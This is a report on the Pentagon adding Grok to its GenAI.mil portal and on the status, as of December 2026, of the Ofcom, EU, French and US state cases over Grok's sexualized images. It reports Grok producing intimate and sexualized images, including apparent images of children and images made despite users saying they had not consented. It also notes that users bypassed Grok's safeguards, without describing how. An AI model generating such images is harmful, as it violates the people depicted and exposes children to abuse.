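The version of Grok on the portal has the planned IL5 clearance, which covers controlled unclassified information but nothing classified. The Department of War's announcement listed three modes (Auto, Fast and Expert), customizable workspaces, projects that keep their contents between sessions, and "playbooks" that staff can save and reuse. ChatGPT has a similar role. In *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026), a person familiar with OpenAI's work gave the example of filling out travel forms.

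The August announcement did not mention two features that Grok was publicly known for: live information from X, which the Pentagon had promised in December, and making or editing images. The Pentagon's version may still include them, since a press release need not list every feature. If the Pentagon did leave out live posts, it avoided one of the clearest risks in the original plan but gave up the main feature that set Grok apart from its rivals.

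The Pentagon also did not say in its announcement what happens to the data Grok receives. *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that the military version of ChatGPT keeps data within its own environment and does not use it for training. The Pentagon may have secured the same terms for Grok in the contract, which remains unpublished.

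By then the White House's June memorandum required agencies to test their AI and make sure it was reliable and controllable. The Pentagon announced Grok's IL5 clearance but did not announce any results from tests of its behavior. An official told Vincent that the department was moving "at wartime speed".

With three models on the portal, users could get "a first, second and third opinion", as Lopez put it in the Pentagon's news story. Different answers would give them a reason to check, but matching answers could still be wrong, because models trained on much of the same text can make the same mistake.

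### How many people use it

GenAI.mil's 1.7 million users on the day Grok launched had all joined before it was available, so the number does not measure interest in Grok. *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (Kelley, 2026) reported nearly the same total on 2 July, two months before the launch. Growth had therefore slowed sharply over the summer, which gave the Pentagon a practical reason to want new models. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a separate figure for Grok's users by December.

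The earlier figures are less consistent. On 1 May the Pentagon reported more than 1.3 million users and hundreds of thousands of "agents" (assistants that staff set up for particular tasks). Two weeks later Stanley told Congress that the portal had over 1.2 million users and more than 60,000 deployed agents. He may have been using older numbers or counting only agents built with one tool. The totals are a rough measure of how often people tried the portal, and they don't measure how much it helped them.

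At a defense technology conference in September, officials with access to GenAI.mil gave Vincent mixed reviews of the portal, though none of the comments she quoted was specifically about Grok. One official refused to see staff who brought in work they had not run through AI at least once, partly to make them learn. Another, who could not connect the portal to an email inbox or other software, warned against overselling the technology. This official paid for a private Claude subscription and used it at home to do in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems.

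## Where the cases against X stood in December 2026

By early December 2026 neither Ofcom nor the European Commission had decided whether X broke the law over Grok's sexualized images, and neither had fined the company for them. French judges had taken over a criminal investigation, and two American states had just sued SpaceX.

### Ofcom narrows its investigation

On 17 February, Ofcom announced a "behavioural audit" of X and Grok, in which its researchers would use Ofcom's own accounts and devices on X during February and March, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications announced a behavioural audit of X and Grok*. The Delft study found Grok still making intimate images during much of the same period, so Ofcom's researchers had a good chance of seeing the same thing. Ofcom did not mention any results from the audit in its 14 October update on the case.

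In that update, *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), Ofcom said it would concentrate on X's duties to protect people in the UK from illegal content. It set aside the duties to assess risks to children and to keep them from seeing pornography. Sexual images of children remain part of the case because they are illegal whoever sees them.

Ofcom made the change after X fixed a problem with its age checks. Users who had not proved they were adults could open pornography that X was supposed to restrict, but only under specific conditions. The problem had no direct connection with the reports about Grok, and X corrected it immediately. Ofcom made no findings on the duties it set aside and may return to them.

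Ofcom had not announced a provisional decision against X by the start of December, almost eleven months into the case. It hoped to publish another update before the end of the year.

Ofcom is also dealing with X over hate and terrorist content, on which X made commitments in May. *X commitments on illegal content separate from Grok probe, UK regulator says* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that this matter is separate from the Grok investigation, but Ofcom (2026) covered both in one news release in October. According to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026), X met its targets for reviewing reports of such content more quickly, but Ofcom was still concerned about how X handled it. Meeting those targets does not show that X has dealt with Grok's images.

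The same article mentioned new restrictions on Grok without describing them. It also cited a Reuters report that Grok was still making sexualized images of people even when users said they had not consented. The article gave no date for that finding, which may predate the restrictions.

### The European Commission has not ruled on Grok

The Commission does not appear to have published any findings on Grok since it opened its case on 26 January. The legal scholar Suzanne Vergnolle still treated the outcome as open on 3 December in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (2026).

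Another DSA case suggests how long the Grok case could take. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), also from 3 December, concerns scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. Meta can now examine the evidence and reply, and a board of national regulators will give its opinion before the Commission can decide on a fine. The preliminary findings came 32 months after the Commission opened the case in April 2024. On the same timetable, X would receive preliminary findings on Grok in about September 2028. One case is a poor basis for a forecast, but it suggests that ten months without findings is not unusual.

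In July the Commission did accept a plan from X, but the plan had nothing to do with Grok's images. It followed the €120 million fine of December 2025, which also concerned the misleading design of X's blue checkmarks, according to The Star's *EU accepts X's plan to fix digital content violations* (2026). The European Commission's *Commission accepts X's action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026) describes what X promised:

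- a better search function for its archive of advertisements
- free access to public data for eligible researchers
- an end to the contract terms that forbid those researchers to collect public data automatically
- an independent audit of the changes.

In June, the board of national regulators had judged the plan insufficient as a whole. The Commission clarified several points and accepted it anyway, giving X six months to carry it out. If X keeps its promise on data, outside researchers should find it easier to measure any future surge of images.

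### French judges take over the criminal investigation

The Paris prosecutors' cybercrime unit opened the French investigation in January 2025, a year before the scandal, according to GBH's *Paris prosecutors raid X offices* (2026). By February 2026 it covered suspected complicity in possessing and spreading sexual images of children, as well as sexually explicit deepfakes and the denial of crimes against humanity. In March Le Monde reported, in an article Vergnolle cites, that prosecutors suspected Musk of encouraging the deepfake controversy to inflate X's value. X announced record engagement during the surge, but that does not show that Musk planned it.

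Musk did not appear for questioning on 20 April. Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026) reported that prosecutors opened a judicial investigation in early May, which put investigating judges in charge. The prosecutors asked the judges to place Musk, the former X chief executive Linda Yaccarino and three companies, including xAI, under formal investigation. In France this makes a person or company an official suspect, but it is neither a conviction nor a decision to hold a trial. According to the prosecutors' statement in Tech Policy Press' *Tracking the Paris Prosecutor's Investigation into Elon Musk's X*, the judges could summon them to be placed under formal investigation or issue a warrant with the same effect.

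Some American coverage made the case sound further along than it was. The Washington Examiner's *French authorities elevate Musk and X investigation to criminal inquiry* referred to an "indictment", but the prosecutors had only made a request, which the judges do not seem to have granted by late August. According to Noude's *Elon Musk : qui est Johanna Brousse* (2026), Johanna Brousse, who heads the prosecutors' cybercrime section, was still calling for Musk's formal investigation in a book due out on 2 September.

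Musk has called the investigation politically motivated. The Washington Examiner reported that the US Justice Department agreed and refused a French request for help. The refusal could make it harder for the judges to obtain evidence held in the United States.

### Virginia and Oregon sue SpaceX

On 23 November the attorneys general of Virginia and Oregon, both Democrats, filed separate lawsuits over Grok's images. They argued that Musk's businesses harmed consumers by avoiding safeguards when they designed and launched Grok, according to *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026). *Virginia and Oregon sue Musk's SpaceX over Grok's sexual deepfakes* (Stanciuc, 2026) called these the first state lawsuits against SpaceX over the images. If so, California's investigation of xAI had not yet led to a suit against SpaceX, xAI's new owner.

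Virginia's case is partly about deception, which puts the focus on what the company told its customers rather than on the users who requested the pictures. The Virginia Attorney General's Office wrote in *Attorneys General Jones and Rayfield File Suit Against SpaceX* that "false reassurances" had misled millions of Virginians with X accounts about the safety of their data and images. The states want money and court orders, and have yet to prove their allegations, according to Free Press Journal's *Virginia & Oregon Sue Elon Musk's Companies* (2026). Virginia had warned the companies in October that it might sue.

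SpaceX replied that users who made prohibited images had deliberately broken its terms of service and worked hard to get around its safeguards. It added that it acts against such accounts and notifies the police, according to Bearing Drift's *States Escalate AI Deepfake Crackdown as Oregon and Virginia Sue SpaceX* (2026). X and xAI offered much the same defense in January, although the requests Reuters reviewed then were plainly worded.

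xAI had already taken one user to court. Clubic's *Un utilisateur génère des contenus illégaux avec Grok, xAI l'attaque en justice* (2026) reported in July that the company was suing someone it accused of bypassing Grok's safeguards to make illegal images. The suit is in line with Musk's promise of consequences for such users. But even if xAI wins, one user's methods would not explain the surge in January.

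### New rules on nudification and intimate images

The EU's ban on AI "nudification" tools, which also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material, began to apply on 2 December. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) explains that the ban is part of an amendment to the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, and that the amendment came into force on 27 July. The timing makes it plausible that the Grok scandal contributed to the ban. Vergnolle discusses the two together but does not claim that one caused the other.

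In Britain, Ofcom (2026) warned technology companies on 9 September that they had only weeks to introduce measures to stop illegal intimate images and deepfakes from spreading. The warning was for the whole industry, so it is weak evidence that the Grok scandal led to the rules.

There is better evidence that Grok influenced the British offense of creating an intimate image without consent, because Kendall announced in her January statement on Grok that the offense would come into force. But Parliament had already passed the law creating it, so the scandal can at most have affected when it took effect.

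### Vergnolle's argument that existing law should have been enough

Vergnolle asks whether Europe needs more rules on AI or should first enforce the ones it has. X did not assess Grok in any of its three annual risk reports under the DSA. She concludes from the legal and technical links between X and Grok that the chatbot is either part of X's service or a "related system", and that X should have assessed it in either case.

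She also criticizes how X assessed the risk of child sexual abuse material. X's reports discussed protecting minors mostly in terms of users' ages and minors' access to the platform. In one report, X called such material a "highly adversarial area" but still classed its spread as a "low risk item". Vergnolle contrasts this with Grok's safety staff, which reportedly consisted of two or three people for most of 2025. By the last quarter of that year, the chatbot had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users.

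Her concern extends beyond X. She doubts the Commission will impose consequences for disinformation or addictive design, where the law is easier to dispute, if it cannot do so for child abuse images, which are plainly illegal.

The record supports much of this. According to IT-Online, the Commission sent X questions about Grok, including some about its antisemitic posts, on 19 September 2025, three months before the surge. By then the press had reported that Grok was undressing women, and campaigners had warned xAI in writing about deepfakes.

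A yearly report could easily have missed a feature like the "Edit image" button, which launched between two editions. Her case therefore gains more from the special report due before a risky launch, a duty listed in the Law Society of Ireland's *X faces probe over Grok roll-out in EU*. If X did not file one, it skipped the step where someone should have asked what strangers would do with the button.

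It is less certain that the law would have prevented the scandal. X writes its own risk assessments. It rated the spread of child abuse material as low risk and might have rated Grok the same way. The Commission can reject such a rating, but the Meta case shows how long that may take. The Commission could have imposed interim measures sooner, and the warnings of 2025 might have justified them, but it would have had to act on a risk before most of the harm occurred.

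A new law banning the tools themselves could also cover services that the DSA does not. The Commission is examining Grok's functions inside X, but users could also make sexual images in private on Grok's own website and app. Vergnolle's reading of "related system" might bring some of those services under the DSA, though the Commission has not decided that question.

She overstates the evidence in two places. She writes that Grok produced "at least" 23,000 child sexual abuse images, but that number was the CCDH's central estimate of sexualized pictures that appeared to show children. She also writes that the lack of safeguards on Grok was no accident. Grok's refusals in May 2025 show that xAI could block such requests, but no regulator has yet found that it left the safeguards out on purpose.

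### Whether any finding concerns the model

No regulator appears to have published a finding about the Grok model itself. The Pentagon would care most about such a finding, because the military version probably shares much of its training with the public one. Ofcom and the European Commission are examining X as a platform, and either could find X at fault even if Grok were no worse than rival models.

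Britain's Online Safety Act also regulates services rather than models. It covers chatbots that can generate pornography, as well as those Kendall described in January, according to Katten's *Ofcom's investigations into AI platforms*. The Act therefore probably covers Grok's own website and app, which reporters had used to make nude images, but Ofcom's open case names only the company that runs X.

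The ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, is investigating how X and xAI handled personal data when they developed and deployed Grok. It had opened the formal investigations by 3 February, GBH reported. A finding about development could be relevant to every version of Grok trained on the same data. But it would concern whether xAI used people's data lawfully, and the Pentagon could not use it to judge how reliably Grok behaves. Ofcom's audit tested Grok's behavior, but only on X, where its instructions and filters may differ from those in the military's version.

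In an August lawsuit, a victim of child sexual abuse accuses xAI of training its AI on images of that abuse. Jonniaux (2026), in *Pédocriminalité : cette plainte pourrait forcer Elon Musk à détruire Grok*, described it as the first case to target the model instead of the chatbot's safeguards, and suggested that it could force Musk to destroy Grok. The accusation is unproven. If a court upheld it, the Pentagon would have to ask whether its own version of Grok came from the same training, because filters added later do not remove what a model has learned.
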